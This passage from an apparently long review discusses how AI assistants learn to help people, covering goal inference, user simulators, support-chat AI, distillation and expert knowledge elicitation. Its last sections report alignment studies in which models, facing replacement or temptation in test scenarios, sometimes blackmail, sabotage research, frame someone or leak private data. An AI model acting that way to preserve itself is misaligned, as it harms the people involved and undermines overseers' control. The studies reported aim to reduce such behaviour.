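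Planning may still be useful after training, for two reasons. First, the search that the researchers turned off was small. It used only 20 imagined games per move, compared with 100 in training, because that was about as many as an ordinary graphics card could run in real time. Second, the test houses were new but came from the same collection as the training houses. If a player wanted to build something quite different, such as a bridge, what the network had learned might not fit, and a longer search might help more.

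### When both partners know the goal

The Minecraft assistants differed in so many ways that we need experiments that changed fewer things at once. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and earn 20 points for delivering it. Both know that the goal is to deliver soup, so the helper doesn't have to infer what its partner wants, only work well with someone who may not do what it expects.

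For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 sets of moves from people playing together and trained a behavior-cloning model on half of the data. In one condition, this clone was the helper. In the other, it was the practice partner for a helper trained by reinforcement learning. A second clone, trained on the other half of the data, stood in for the human during the tests.

The helper that had practiced with the clone generally scored higher than the clone did as a helper. Both depended on the same human recordings, so the difference came from scored practice, which let the helper find out what worked with a partner like the clone. This supports using imitation to model the person who needs help, as the Minecraft planner did.

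Helpers that had practiced only with copies of themselves did extremely well together, but with the simulated human they struggled even to match the clone. Training against oneself works in Go because an opponent's mistake can only help the player, whereas in a shared task a partner's mistake hurts both. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI plans on its partner making the best move and aims for a result worth 8, but the partner chooses differently and they get 1. The clone sometimes walked into its partner and got stuck, but it was still a better guide to how people play than the assumption that they play perfectly.

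Explicit planning was less reliable than practice, and it was feasible in only two of the kitchens. A planner with an exact model of its partner did well in those two, but one that relied on the first clone while playing with the second could do much worse, because the pair got stuck. With real people, the helper that had practiced with the clone did better than the self-trained helpers in most kitchens, but by less than in simulation. That test did not pair people with the clone, so we know only from simulation that the practiced helper did better than the clone itself.

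### When only the guess about the goal changes

In household simulations, researchers can make the reverse comparison by keeping the planning the same and changing how the AI infers the goal. In *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021), an AI watches a simulated person do a household task once to work out the goal, then helps that person do the same task. Because the AI watches before it helps, researchers can check whether a poor helper misunderstood the goal or understood it but got in the way.

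A minister's aide seldom gets a demonstration beforehand. *NOPA* (2023) introduced an online version in which the helper must infer the person's goal while helping. The person may be setting the table, filling the dishwasher, stocking the fridge, preparing a meal or getting snacks. The helper can be unsure which objects the person needs, how many, and where they should go.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this version in *MindZero* to compare ways of guessing the goal. The same planner chose the helper's actions in every condition, and only the language model supplying the guesses changed. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to propose several possible goals with a probability for each. They rewarded it for proposing goals that were plausible for a household and made the person's observed actions likely, and for not becoming certain too early. Nobody had to tell the model what the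 person wanted. The table shows how much faster the person finished with help. A speedup of 20 percent means that working alone would take 20 percent longer.

| Source of the guesses | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Random goals | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B after this training | 19.1% |

A planner given bad guesses was thus no help. Keeping several possibilities open also mattered. The speedup fell to 10.3 percent when the researchers trained the model to name only its best guess, and to 5.2 percent when they removed the reward for staying uncertain.

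Twelve people later did four of the tasks themselves. They were 2.6 percent faster with the original Qwen3-4B, 19.7 percent faster with the trained version, and 23.4 percent faster with Gemini-3-Flash. The difference between the trained Qwen and Gemini was not statistically significant. Gemini had no special training for this task, so general training can already give a model a good deal of skill at inferring goals. But we can't tell from this result how much of that skill came from imitating text and how much from later training with rewards.

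In a simpler grid game, the trained models achieved speedups of 23 to 24.5 percent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini produced no speedup because they kept changing their guesses and the helper kept turning around. This comparison is less fair because only the trained models' instructions included a hint that the person always picks up the nearer object first.

Imitation can get in the way of later learning. Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, could not write its guesses in the required format, so the researchers first had it copy answers from a larger model. It learned the format, but they think it also memorized the larger model's poor guesses. The training that had worked well for Qwen3-4B then raised Llama's speedup only from 2.3 to 4.3 percent.

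The results show how much a planner gains from inferring the goal well. None of the helpers in this study had learned by copying a human helper, so we can't tell how an imitator would have done.

### Looking ahead in conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) came closer to repeating the Minecraft comparison with a language assistant in *CollabLLM*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to help edit documents, write code and solve mathematics problems. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played a user who knew the goal but started with a vague request.

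Their program scored a reply by continuing the conversation three times, for up to two more turns each time, and averaging the results. The score combined success at the task with a rating of how engaging the assistant was, minus a penalty for length. One version of the assistant learned by SFT to copy the GPT-4o replies that had scored best. Others were trained on the scores by reinforcement learning, with either PPO or direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two replies more likely. The document scores in the table measure similarity to the article the simulated user had in mind, and the other columns give the percentage of problems solved.

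| Assistant | Documents | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Original model, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the best-scoring replies | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| DPO with continued practice | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

On these measures, SFT was only slightly better than telling the original model to ask questions. PPO and DPO, which learn from the scores, usually improved on SFT, but the gains were uneven. On 200 mathematics problems, PPO solved one fewer than SFT and DPO solved six more.

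However, this SFT assistant copied replies that the program had selected by looking ahead, much as the Minecraft network copied the search, so it was not an ordinary imitator. Its 500 training conversations per task came from a different model, so they did not cover the situations that its own replies would lead to. The PPO version started from the SFT version and received further training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using rewards.

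Another of their experiments does isolate the effect of looking ahead. On the document task, they trained assistants with the same kinds of reward, but scored some assistants' replies immediately and others' by how the conversation continued. The assistants trained on later results did better. An example about code suggests why. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without saying whether to keep punctuation or common words. One reply contains a complete program based on guesses, and the other asks what the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the first. A score based only on whether the code works gives both replies zero, since the first program is wrong and the second reply contains no program. The question leads to a correct program two turns later, so a score must take those turns into account to reward asking it.

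An assistant could also earn such rewards by asking about everything, which would not be responsive. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on code with ambiguous and clear questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions and 28 percent of the clear ones, compared with 16 and 10 percent for the original model. The gap between the two kinds of question grew from about 7 points to 25, so training made the assistant better at telling when to ask, although it also nearly tripled the number of unnecessary questions.

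In a study with 201 people, those who wrote a document with the trained assistant were 17.6 percent more satisfied and finished 10.4 percent sooner than those who used the original model. People took longer when the original model was told to ask questions than they did with the trained assistant, because it asked many unnecessary ones. Some users of the trained assistant complained that it made them repeat themselves. The study did not include the SFT version, so it did not compare the planner with the imitator.

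The table sets out what each of these comparisons can tell us.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft: SFT and AssistanceZero | The houses and the simulated player | Kind and amount of training data, use of the reward, goal inference and search |
| Minecraft: PPO and AssistanceZero | The simulated player and access to an exact score | Goal inference, search and amount of practice |
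| Overcooked: clone as helper and clone as practice partner | The human recordings and a goal known to both players | Practice with a reward |
| MindZero: before and after training | The planner and the underlying model | Goal inference |
| CollabLLM: immediate and later scoring | The model, the task and the ingredients of the reward | How far the scoring looked ahead |

Only the Overcooked comparison gave the imitator and the competing assistant the same human data, and its task had no hidden goal. No experiment here compares a planner with an imitator trained on plenty of demonstrations from a skilled helper who saw only what the assistant would see.

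### Are the simulated users realistic?

Most of these helpers practiced with a simulated person, so they may have learned to help in ways that don't suit real people. Language researchers usually simulate the user by telling a chatbot to play the part. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots do this badly. They instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to predict what the human would write next in about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Like the cloned players in Minecraft and Overcooked, it is a behavior-cloning model of the person being helped.

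A program that detects AI writing rated real users' messages 90 percent likely to be human-written, compared with 80 percent for UserLM-8b's messages and 3 percent for GPT-4o's when it played a user. When the assistant in a test conversation said it didn't know the answer to the user's question and asked for help, GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for UserLM-8b. A model that has learned to be helpful tends to help the assistant, which makes the assistant look better than it is. Stronger chatbots were not reliably better at playing users and were sometimes worse.

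Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o assist different simulated users with 65 programming and mathematics tasks. It scored 74.6 percent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b revealed only about 76 percent of the necessary information, against about 85 percent for GPT-4o, and often added demands that weren't in the original task, such as forbidding a standard function. So not all of the drop reflects a failure to understand realistic people. Real users also leave out information and add demands, but the researchers did not test GPT-4o with real people on the same tasks, so we can't say which score is closer to what it would get with them.

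In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether this realism affects the assistant. They trained several copies of a small language model by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. The judges scoring the conversations could see the user's goal, but the assistant could not, so this privileged information affected the grades without giving the assistant anything to copy.

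Next, 283 people chatted with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing chatbot to the untrained one 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages to the untrained one 58 percent of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing chatbot 57 percent of the time.

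Tests with the role-playing chatbot as the user would have hidden this difference, because the two trained assistants scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. In a related test, the gap between assistants widened as the conversation went on, as we would expect if the one trained with role-play kept receiving kinds of messages that were not in its training.

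On a benchmark made from real conversations, the realistic simulator helped most in creative writing, role-playing and editing. It had no significant benefit in mathematics or programming, where success depends more on solving the problem than on working out what the user wants. The assistant improved as the imitation of the principal improved. Making the fine-tuned simulator larger significantly improved the assistant it trained, while making the role-playing chatbot larger did not.

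These language assistants all had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and current commercial models may already infer much of what this training taught the smaller ones. An assistant's benchmark score can also rise without users noticing an improvement. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), reinforcement learning with each of several simulated users raised a small assistant's score on a checklist of what good replies should contain. Training with the role-playing chatbot also raised the checklist score of Suh and colleagues' assistant, from 51.1 to 53.6 percent, but the people who used that assistant liked it no better than the original.

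## When has imitation passed on tacit judgment?

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) assistant in Minecraft had nine recorded sessions of help to copy, whereas a company that answers customers' questions by chat may record millions of conversations, including how each customer replied and whether the problem was resolved. The strongest evidence that a machine can learn part of a good helper's judgment by copying comes from one such company's recordings, though imitation was not the only factor.

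### Copying the best support workers

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses for a large software company. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and much of that time was spent finding the problem. The best workers often asked more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which took longer at first but made them less likely to spend time on the wrong problem. Workers also had to calm angry customers and explain complicated things simply, skills that are hard to measure or write down.

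Another firm fine-tuned a GPT language model on recorded chats to make a tool that suggested replies during a conversation and linked to technical documents. Only the worker saw the suggestions, and could send, edit or ignore them. The tool made no suggestion when it had been trained on too few similar cases.

The company introduced the tool mainly in the fall and winter of 2020–21. Only two people ran the training sessions, and managers spread each team across several sessions so that customers would not have to wait. Workers on the same team therefore got access at different times. In October 2020 about 5 percent of a team's active workers had the tool on average, and by January about 70 percent did. The researchers used these differences to estimate its effect with the equation

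*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β AIᵢₜ + γ*X*ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

*y* is the number of problems that worker *i* resolved per hour in month *t*. The term α accounts for each worker's usual level, δ for anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and *X* for time in the job. AI is 1 if the worker had the tool and 0 otherwise, so β measures the tool's effect, and ε is what the other terms don't explain.

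The estimate of β was 0.30 problems per hour, a gain of 15 percent. Chats became shorter and workers handled more of them at once, while customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved hardly changed. Managers chose who got the tool first, so the timing was not random, but the estimate rose to 0.55 when the researchers relied on the date each worker's team began using the tool. A small pilot assigned access at random, and the 22 workers who received it improved by a similar amount. But the researchers could not identify the pilot's control group, so they had to compare these workers with other colleagues.

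With the tool, the least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36 percent more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Workers in their first month gained 0.7 problems per hour, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New workers with the tool reached 2.5 problems per hour after two months, which took workers without it eight to ten months. We would expect this pattern if the tool was passing on what the best workers already knew.

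The best workers resolved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool's advice distracted these workers, or that they accepted an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. The decline could also harm later versions of the tool, which learn from the best workers' conversations.

### What the novices learned

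A novice who only pastes in suggestions has not acquired any judgment. The researchers could check whether novices had learned from the suggestions because the tool sometimes broke down. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed the system, and nearly every chat went without suggestions, compared with the usual 30 to 40 percent.

Workers who had used the tool for only a month were not much faster during such outages than before they got it, but after three months they were faster. Workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved, while those who had mostly ignored them did not, although they had spent just as long in the job. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and the estimates are noisy because outages were rare. The researchers also knew only how long these chats lasted, not whether the workers solved the problem.

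*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found something similar within single conversations. The assistant mainly helped at the beginning, when workers were diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. Workers who had used it continued to respond faster and take a larger part in the conversation after its help ended, but this may have been because the conversation started better, not because they had learned a new skill.

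Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined whether novices came to write like top performers. They represented the meaning of the chats as lists of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity between high-skilled and low-skilled workers' chats stayed at about 0.55 without the tool and rose to 0.61 with it. For comparison, the similarity between a worker's own chats from one month to the next was 0.67 before the tool arrived. Low-skilled workers changed their writing more than high-skilled ones did, which suggests that the gap narrowed mostly because low-skilled workers came to write more like high-skilled ones.

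The researchers call this evidence "only suggestive," partly because customers' questions also affect what workers write. Both groups also received suggestions from the same tool. If they sent the same suggested sentences, their chats would become more alike even if nobody had learned anything. The outages are therefore better evidence of learning, though they can't show which skills the workers learned.

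For the novices, the tool worked rather like on-policy correction. It showed them what an experienced worker might say in a conversation they had got into themselves, and they could then see how the customer responded. Before the tool, they met weekly with a manager who could review only a few of their chats. Managers often told them to reduce their handling time without explaining that asking more questions at the start would help them do so.

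### How much of this was imitation?

The developers trained the tool on more than example conversations. They labeled each conversation with its outcomes, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took, and marked which workers the company considered top performers. A model trained only to imitate would have learned from good and bad workers alike. The developers then trained the model further, using a process similar to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to favor replies that were empathetic and professional and that pointed to the right documents.

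Workers also chose which of the tool's suggestions to use, and on average they followed only 38 percent. Productivity rose about 10 percent among the fifth of workers who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and nearly 25 percent among the fifth who followed the most. So the suggestions were probably useful, but workers still had to judge which ones suited the customer. We can't tell from these results how well the tool would have done alone.

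We can't say how much of the gain came from the outcome labels, the extra training or the links to documents, because nobody compared versions of the tool with and without each. But the developers didn't write rules for diagnosing a fault or soothing an angry customer. They supplied a way to tell good conversations from bad ones, and the conversations served as examples of what to do. This is a reasonable case of imitation passing on tacit judgment, with scores helping to choose what to imitate.

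The recordings were unusually good material because they contained the workers' questions as well as their solutions. The workers had to ask, since they could find out what was wrong only by chatting with the customer. Collins argues that learning from text is not socialization, but these texts also recorded how customers reacted to each attempt. The workers had some private information, as when a manager told one of them how to fix a new software bug. But such a fix works for every customer with the bug, so it is the kind of shared rule that Zhu and colleagues found a student could learn.

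The tool also helped with unusual problems. The researchers found that it shortened chats by about 10 percent on the two most common topics, which made up half of all chats, by 14 percent on moderately rare topics, and by 11 percent on the rarest. Among problems that were equally common overall, it saved the most time on those the individual worker had seldom handled. A new worker may never have set up child support deductions from an employee's wages, but the tool had learned from thousands of workers, including some who had done so.

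### From copied style to copied reasoning

Some of what the tool copied was only style. For example, it suggested "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" because such phrases had accompanied good outcomes in the recordings. Customers may like the phrase, or the workers who solve problems may happen to use it.

In 2023 there was good reason to suspect that language models trained to imitate other models learned little except their style. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). Raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer judged about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The table shows what the imitation models had and hadn't learned, and its last row is for a model with 13 billion parameters.

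| Measure | Before copying | After copying | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Sounds authoritative | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Answers factual questions correctly | 20% | 15% | 31% |

In one example, the copy explained the difference between two machine-learning methods as confidently and methodically as ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong. The judges were not experts and could easily miss such errors, just as the social scientists could hardly tell physicists' answers from other people's.

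Imitation worked better when it was narrower. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, its score on similar questions rose from 20 to 27. They concluded that a small amount of fine-tuning mostly helps a model use what it already knows, and that developers who want broader ability should start with a better model.

Developers later began to copy long worked solutions as well as finished answers. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning (RL) to train its R1 model to reason at length, then fine-tuned smaller models on R1's output, a process called distillation. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, several of these smaller models learned from about 800,000 selected examples. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports an average benchmark score of 71.55 for DeepSeek's distilled model and 58.45 for its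 model trained only with RL. Another developer, Mistral, made a similar comparison and found a smaller difference, 60.71 against 58.91.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave a distilled model and the model it started from many attempts at each problem. The distilled model solved more problems however many attempts both had, so copying had not only made it more consistent but also taught it ways of reasoning that the original did not use. The paper found that RL, by contrast, mostly helped models succeed more reliably at problems they could already solve sometimes.

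R1's solutions also included the points where it checked its work or changed its approach. Self-distillation teachers that had seen the solution wrote "wait" less often as a result, but R1 had no answer in its prompt. A student could therefore copy some of R1's judgment about when to reconsider. Better starting models probably helped too, as Gudibande and colleagues had expected.

R1 had learned through RL much of what its student models copied, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) concludes that further progress may require stronger starting models and more RL. Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to recent Chinese models. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a US official describes industrial-scale distillation as the main reason those models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese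 developers call it one factor among several.

### A teacher that sees what the user wants

People asking for help often leave out part of what they want, whereas a mathematics problem usually includes everything needed to solve it. In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models to help with incomplete requests by having them copy a teacher that knew what had been left out.

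The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to simulate users. Each user had a fixed profile and a changing state, which was a written record of the user's current goals, beliefs, mood and trust in the assistant. The simulator updated the state before writing each of the user's messages. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini, called the Oracle, read the state and wrote the assistant's reply. The student models then learned through supervised fine-tuning to produce the Oracle's replies from the profile and the conversation alone.

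Of the 8,244 training examples, only 3,312 were dialogues. The rest were questions and answers about the simulated users. The researchers trained three small models and tested them on separate benchmarks. One benchmark in the table tests whether a reply respects preferences that the user stated or implied earlier. The other two use short stories, each in two versions, about people who may or may not have noticed a change. The model must identify what the person believes or predict what they will do, and it gets credit only if it is right in both versions.

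| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing replies that follow preferences | 23.4 → 56.8 | 24.5 → 65.4 | 52.5 → 79.1 |
| Saying what a character believes | 31.0 → 44.0 | 18.5 → 43.3 | 30.2 → 22.0 |
| Saying what a character will do | 23.5 → 31.0 | 39.5 → 57.3 | 59.2 → 52.2 |

All three models became much better at following preferences. But OLMo lost 8.2 and 7.0 points on the two story tests, while gaining 2.2 points on another test of reasoning about beliefs. Wang and colleagues could not say why. A model can evidently learn to give replies that suit people better without getting better at working out what people believe.

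Most of the improvement in replies came from the dialogues. Llama scored 66.0 on following preferences after training on the dialogues alone and 22.7 after training on the questions and answers alone. The questions and answers improved its reasoning about beliefs more than the dialogues did. The dialogue set was the smaller of the two, so the amount of data can't explain why it produced better replies.

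We can't tell from the experiment whether the gain came from the Oracle knowing the user's hidden state, because Wang and colleagues did not train a student on replies from a teacher without that knowledge. They did run a version in which the Oracle saw only the profile, but they used it to judge how realistic the simulated user was.

The Oracle's instructions to consider what this specific person needed and to fit the reply to their mood and expertise might explain it instead. Without such instructions, GPT-4o-mini scored 21.1 on following preferences, well below all three students, so the students had not simply copied its usual behavior. They may have copied the habit of attending to the user, which a teacher could demonstrate from the profile and conversation without seeing the state.

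For a fairer test, researchers could give a second teacher the same conversations, profile and instructions but no state, and have it rewrite only the assistant's replies. They could then train two identical students, one on each set of conversations. They would also need to test the students with real people, which Wang and colleagues have not done, and check whether the students ask questions when a request is unclear.

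### Goals that the conversation reveals

A teacher that knows the user's goal can still be worth copying, even though a student that sees only the conversation learns an average of the teacher's replies across all the goals that fit it. If the conversation leaves little doubt about the goal, nearly all the replies in that average serve the same goal.

In the briefing example, the clone of the informed aide scored only 0.04 when there were no clues and a note was 60 percent likely, but 0.81 when the lawyer's name made a file 95 percent likely. In general, if one of the two documents has probability *p* of being right given the visible evidence, the clone scores (2*p* − 1)² on average. Asking scores 0.8, so the clone outscores it only when *p* is above about 0.95.

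Conversations often provide evidence this strong, as one earlier remark can settle what kind of help a customer needs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of a customer who can't track employees' hours on business trips. If the customer has already mentioned having the premium version of the software, the feature should work and the support worker has to find the fault, whereas a customer with the standard version needs to upgrade.

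The preference test in *Mind2Dialogue* was similar in that the user had already stated or implied the preference, so the students had the information they needed. Before training, they apparently lacked the judgment to use it, and many replies that fit the user could supply some of that judgment.

An informed teacher also avoids some mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that a teacher who has to guess the user's state can guess wrong, and its student then learns from the wrong reply. The table compares students that perfectly copy three teachers in the two cases from the briefing example. The careful teacher sends a file when it sees the lawyer's name and otherwise asks. The careless teacher overlooks the name and always sends a note.

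| Teacher the student copied | Lawyer on the invitation | No clues |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what the minister wants | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Doesn't know, but is careful | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Doesn't know, and is careless | −0.90 | 0.20 |

The careful teacher is the best to copy in both cases. If developers have only the careless one, telling it the goal helps its student a great deal when there is a clue and makes the student slightly worse when there isn't. GPT-4o-mini's score of 21.1 suggests that it often overlooks users' preferences on its own, so the hidden state may well have helped the students in *Mind2Dialogue*. The best support workers were more like the careful teacher, because they had to ask to find out what was wrong.

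## Does teaching the reasons along with the behavior help?

A recorded support chat shows which questions a good worker asked, but not what made the worker think of them. A learner has to guess the reasons from examples and may guess wrong, as Tobias did. One remedy is to ask good helpers to explain their choices, then teach the explanations along with the behavior. If Polanyi was right that we know more than we can tell, the explanations will be incomplete, but a learner may still learn from them which features of a situation matter.

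### Getting rules out of experts

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers tried to do this with expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by an expert. A rule might be that if a patient has certain symptoms and a certain test result, a particular infection is likely. An interviewer questioned the expert, wrote down the rules, tried the program on real cases, and went back to the expert when the program got one wrong. This could work well in a narrow field. MYCIN, a Stanford program with several hundred rules, recommended antibiotics about as well as specialists did. But getting the rules was so slow that Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, called it the bottleneck of the approach. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a review of research on human performance, also describes extracting an expert's knowledge as difficult.

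Experts leave things out partly because long practice has made their knowledge automatic. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes how researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway through the neck, then interviewed them in detail to find out what they had omitted. In a similar study of colonoscopy, three surgeons mentioned 26 to 50 percent of the steps and 25 to 43 percent of the decisions while teaching. Any instructions the minister's aide wrote for a successor would probably have similar gaps.

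### What the nurses noticed

More specific questions can fill some of these gaps. In a study published in 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed 17 experienced nurses who cared for premature babies. Such nurses sometimes suspected sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, before blood tests confirmed it, and often attributed this to intuition. The researchers had each nurse go back over a particular case and say what she had noticed at each point, instead of asking her for general rules. They call this the critical decision method. According to the grant database Grantome, they planned to summarize the answers in a profile for both experienced and novice nurses to evaluate.

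The interviews produced 70 cues, 25 of which were not in the medical or training literature of the time. Many were small changes in a baby's color, breathing or activity that would mean little on their own. Some were the opposite of the signs in adults. For example, an adult with an infection often becomes irritable, while a premature baby with an infection may become unusually quiet.

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same method to study how nurses recognize necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that destroys part of a baby's bowel. Textbooks usually listed its signs without separating early from late ones. Militello used interviews with 19 nurses to sort the signs into three groups. The table lists the main signs.

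| Early signs in the gut | Signs of infection | Late signs in the gut |
|---|---|---|
| Swelling belly | Change in color | Discolored belly |
| Milk left in the stomach | Change in activity | Hard or tender belly |
| Hidden blood in the stool | More pauses in breathing | No bowel sounds |
| Visible loops of bowel | Look of the baby | Visible blood in the stool |

An experienced nurse who sees one or two of the early signs watches for others and checks the baby's chart for a harmless explanation. If at least two early signs occur together with signs of infection, she will usually tell a doctor or the nurse in charge. Any late sign needs immediate attention. A new nurse could learn this from a page of text, but one item on the list is just "look of the baby." She can learn from it to pay attention to the baby's appearance, but not what a sick baby looks like, so she still needs to see many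 babies, preferably beside someone who can point out how the sick ones look different.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between nurses with at least five years in neonatal care and those with one to three. Perhaps two years of nursing is enough to learn these strategies. But because the two groups differed so little, the interviews don't show that the strategies made the experts better than the novices. The nurses also described cases from memory, already knowing how each case had ended. Militello partly allowed for this by asking about wrong hunches and cases the nurses had missed.

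Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, tested whether experts' reasons help learners. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes his method. Trainees read about an emergency, stop at several points to rank possible actions, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same actions, and why. On the last of four emergencies, 14 new fire lieutenants who had seen the experts' answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts, compared with 73.6 for 15 who had not.

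Klein and Borders adapted the method to teach Marines and soldiers to deal with civilians without making enemies of them. That work is closer to helping than firefighting is, because it depends on reading another person. Three hours of paper exercises improved agreement with the experts by 28 percent compared with a control group, and one hour on a tablet improved it by 21 percent. Klein and Borders think the trainees learned most from the reasons. But Hintze's control group saw neither the reasons nor the rankings, so his study doesn't show how much the reasons added. The scores also measure agreement with experts, not how the trainees treated anyone.

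### Two models and the same cheese

Researchers can separate reasons from behavior more cleanly in a language model, because they can give two copies the same demonstrations but different explanations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this by adding a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They generated many articles and other texts discussing a model spec, which is a document describing how a developer wants a model to behave. They trained the model to predict these texts, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations.

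In the simplest experiment, the demonstrations were conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone could prefer these cheeses because they are affordable, because they are American, or for no further reason. One copy of a small Llama model first trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same cheese conversations. Afterward, the first preferred cheaper things in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies that trained on the documents but not the conversations generalized less well.

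More than one reason could explain the cheese conversations, as with the 120 identical briefings by Mara and Tobias. The documents specified which reason the model should prefer. A newcomer in the minister's office could similarly benefit from a memo explaining that a briefing's form depends on what the minister has to do with it.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on more serious behavior. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking private data. The demonstrations were single chat exchanges, quite unlike the test. The spec explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The table shows how often two models took a harmful action.

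| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the training below | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is the fairer baseline because the training there also gives the model reasons, written out before each answer. Training on documents and then on demonstrations without such reasoning still did better on both models. Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone did nearly as well as the combination.

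The documents mattered most when demonstrations were scarce. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, a model also trained on the documents needed about a tenth as many demonstrations with written reasoning as a model trained only on those demonstrations to reach the same result. With the most data, the demonstration-only model caught up and both almost stopped taking harmful actions, though a harder test might still have separated them. These comparisons used one training run each, so the exact reduction is uncertain. If a developer can produce unlimited good demonstrations with reasoning, the documents may be unnecessary, but the minister's office would need far more briefings than an aide will write.

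### Conduct with and without an explanation

Anthropic found a similar advantage when it included the reasons in the demonstrations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. It took the harmful action 22 percent of the time on average. To reduce this, they first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a very similar temptation and did nothing wrong, but the rate fell only to 15 percent.

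They next generated examples with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to act openly within established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant in these examples also resisted the temptation, but was more likely to discuss why. Training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1 percent.

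A dataset of only 3 million tokens worked as well as the 85 million tokens. In its conversations, a user asked for advice about an ethical problem, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant faced no temptation itself. The model trained on this advice also did better on an older, broader test of misconduct than models trained on either set of temptations. Imitating the test cases taught Claude Sonnet 4.5 to almost never resort to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models that had not trained on those cases.

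To make the advice conversations, Claude wrote a first reply, compared it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, the trained model took harmful actions 19 percent of the time instead of about 1 percent. The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it. The extra instructions may also have changed how the assistant acted in ways a filter for misconduct would not detect. Researchers could isolate the effect of the reasons by deleting the explanations from the better examples but keeping the actions, then training a second model on the result. Kutasov and colleagues don't report such a test.

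They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs that described the characters' thoughts as well as their actions. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

### Why an explanation might help an imitator

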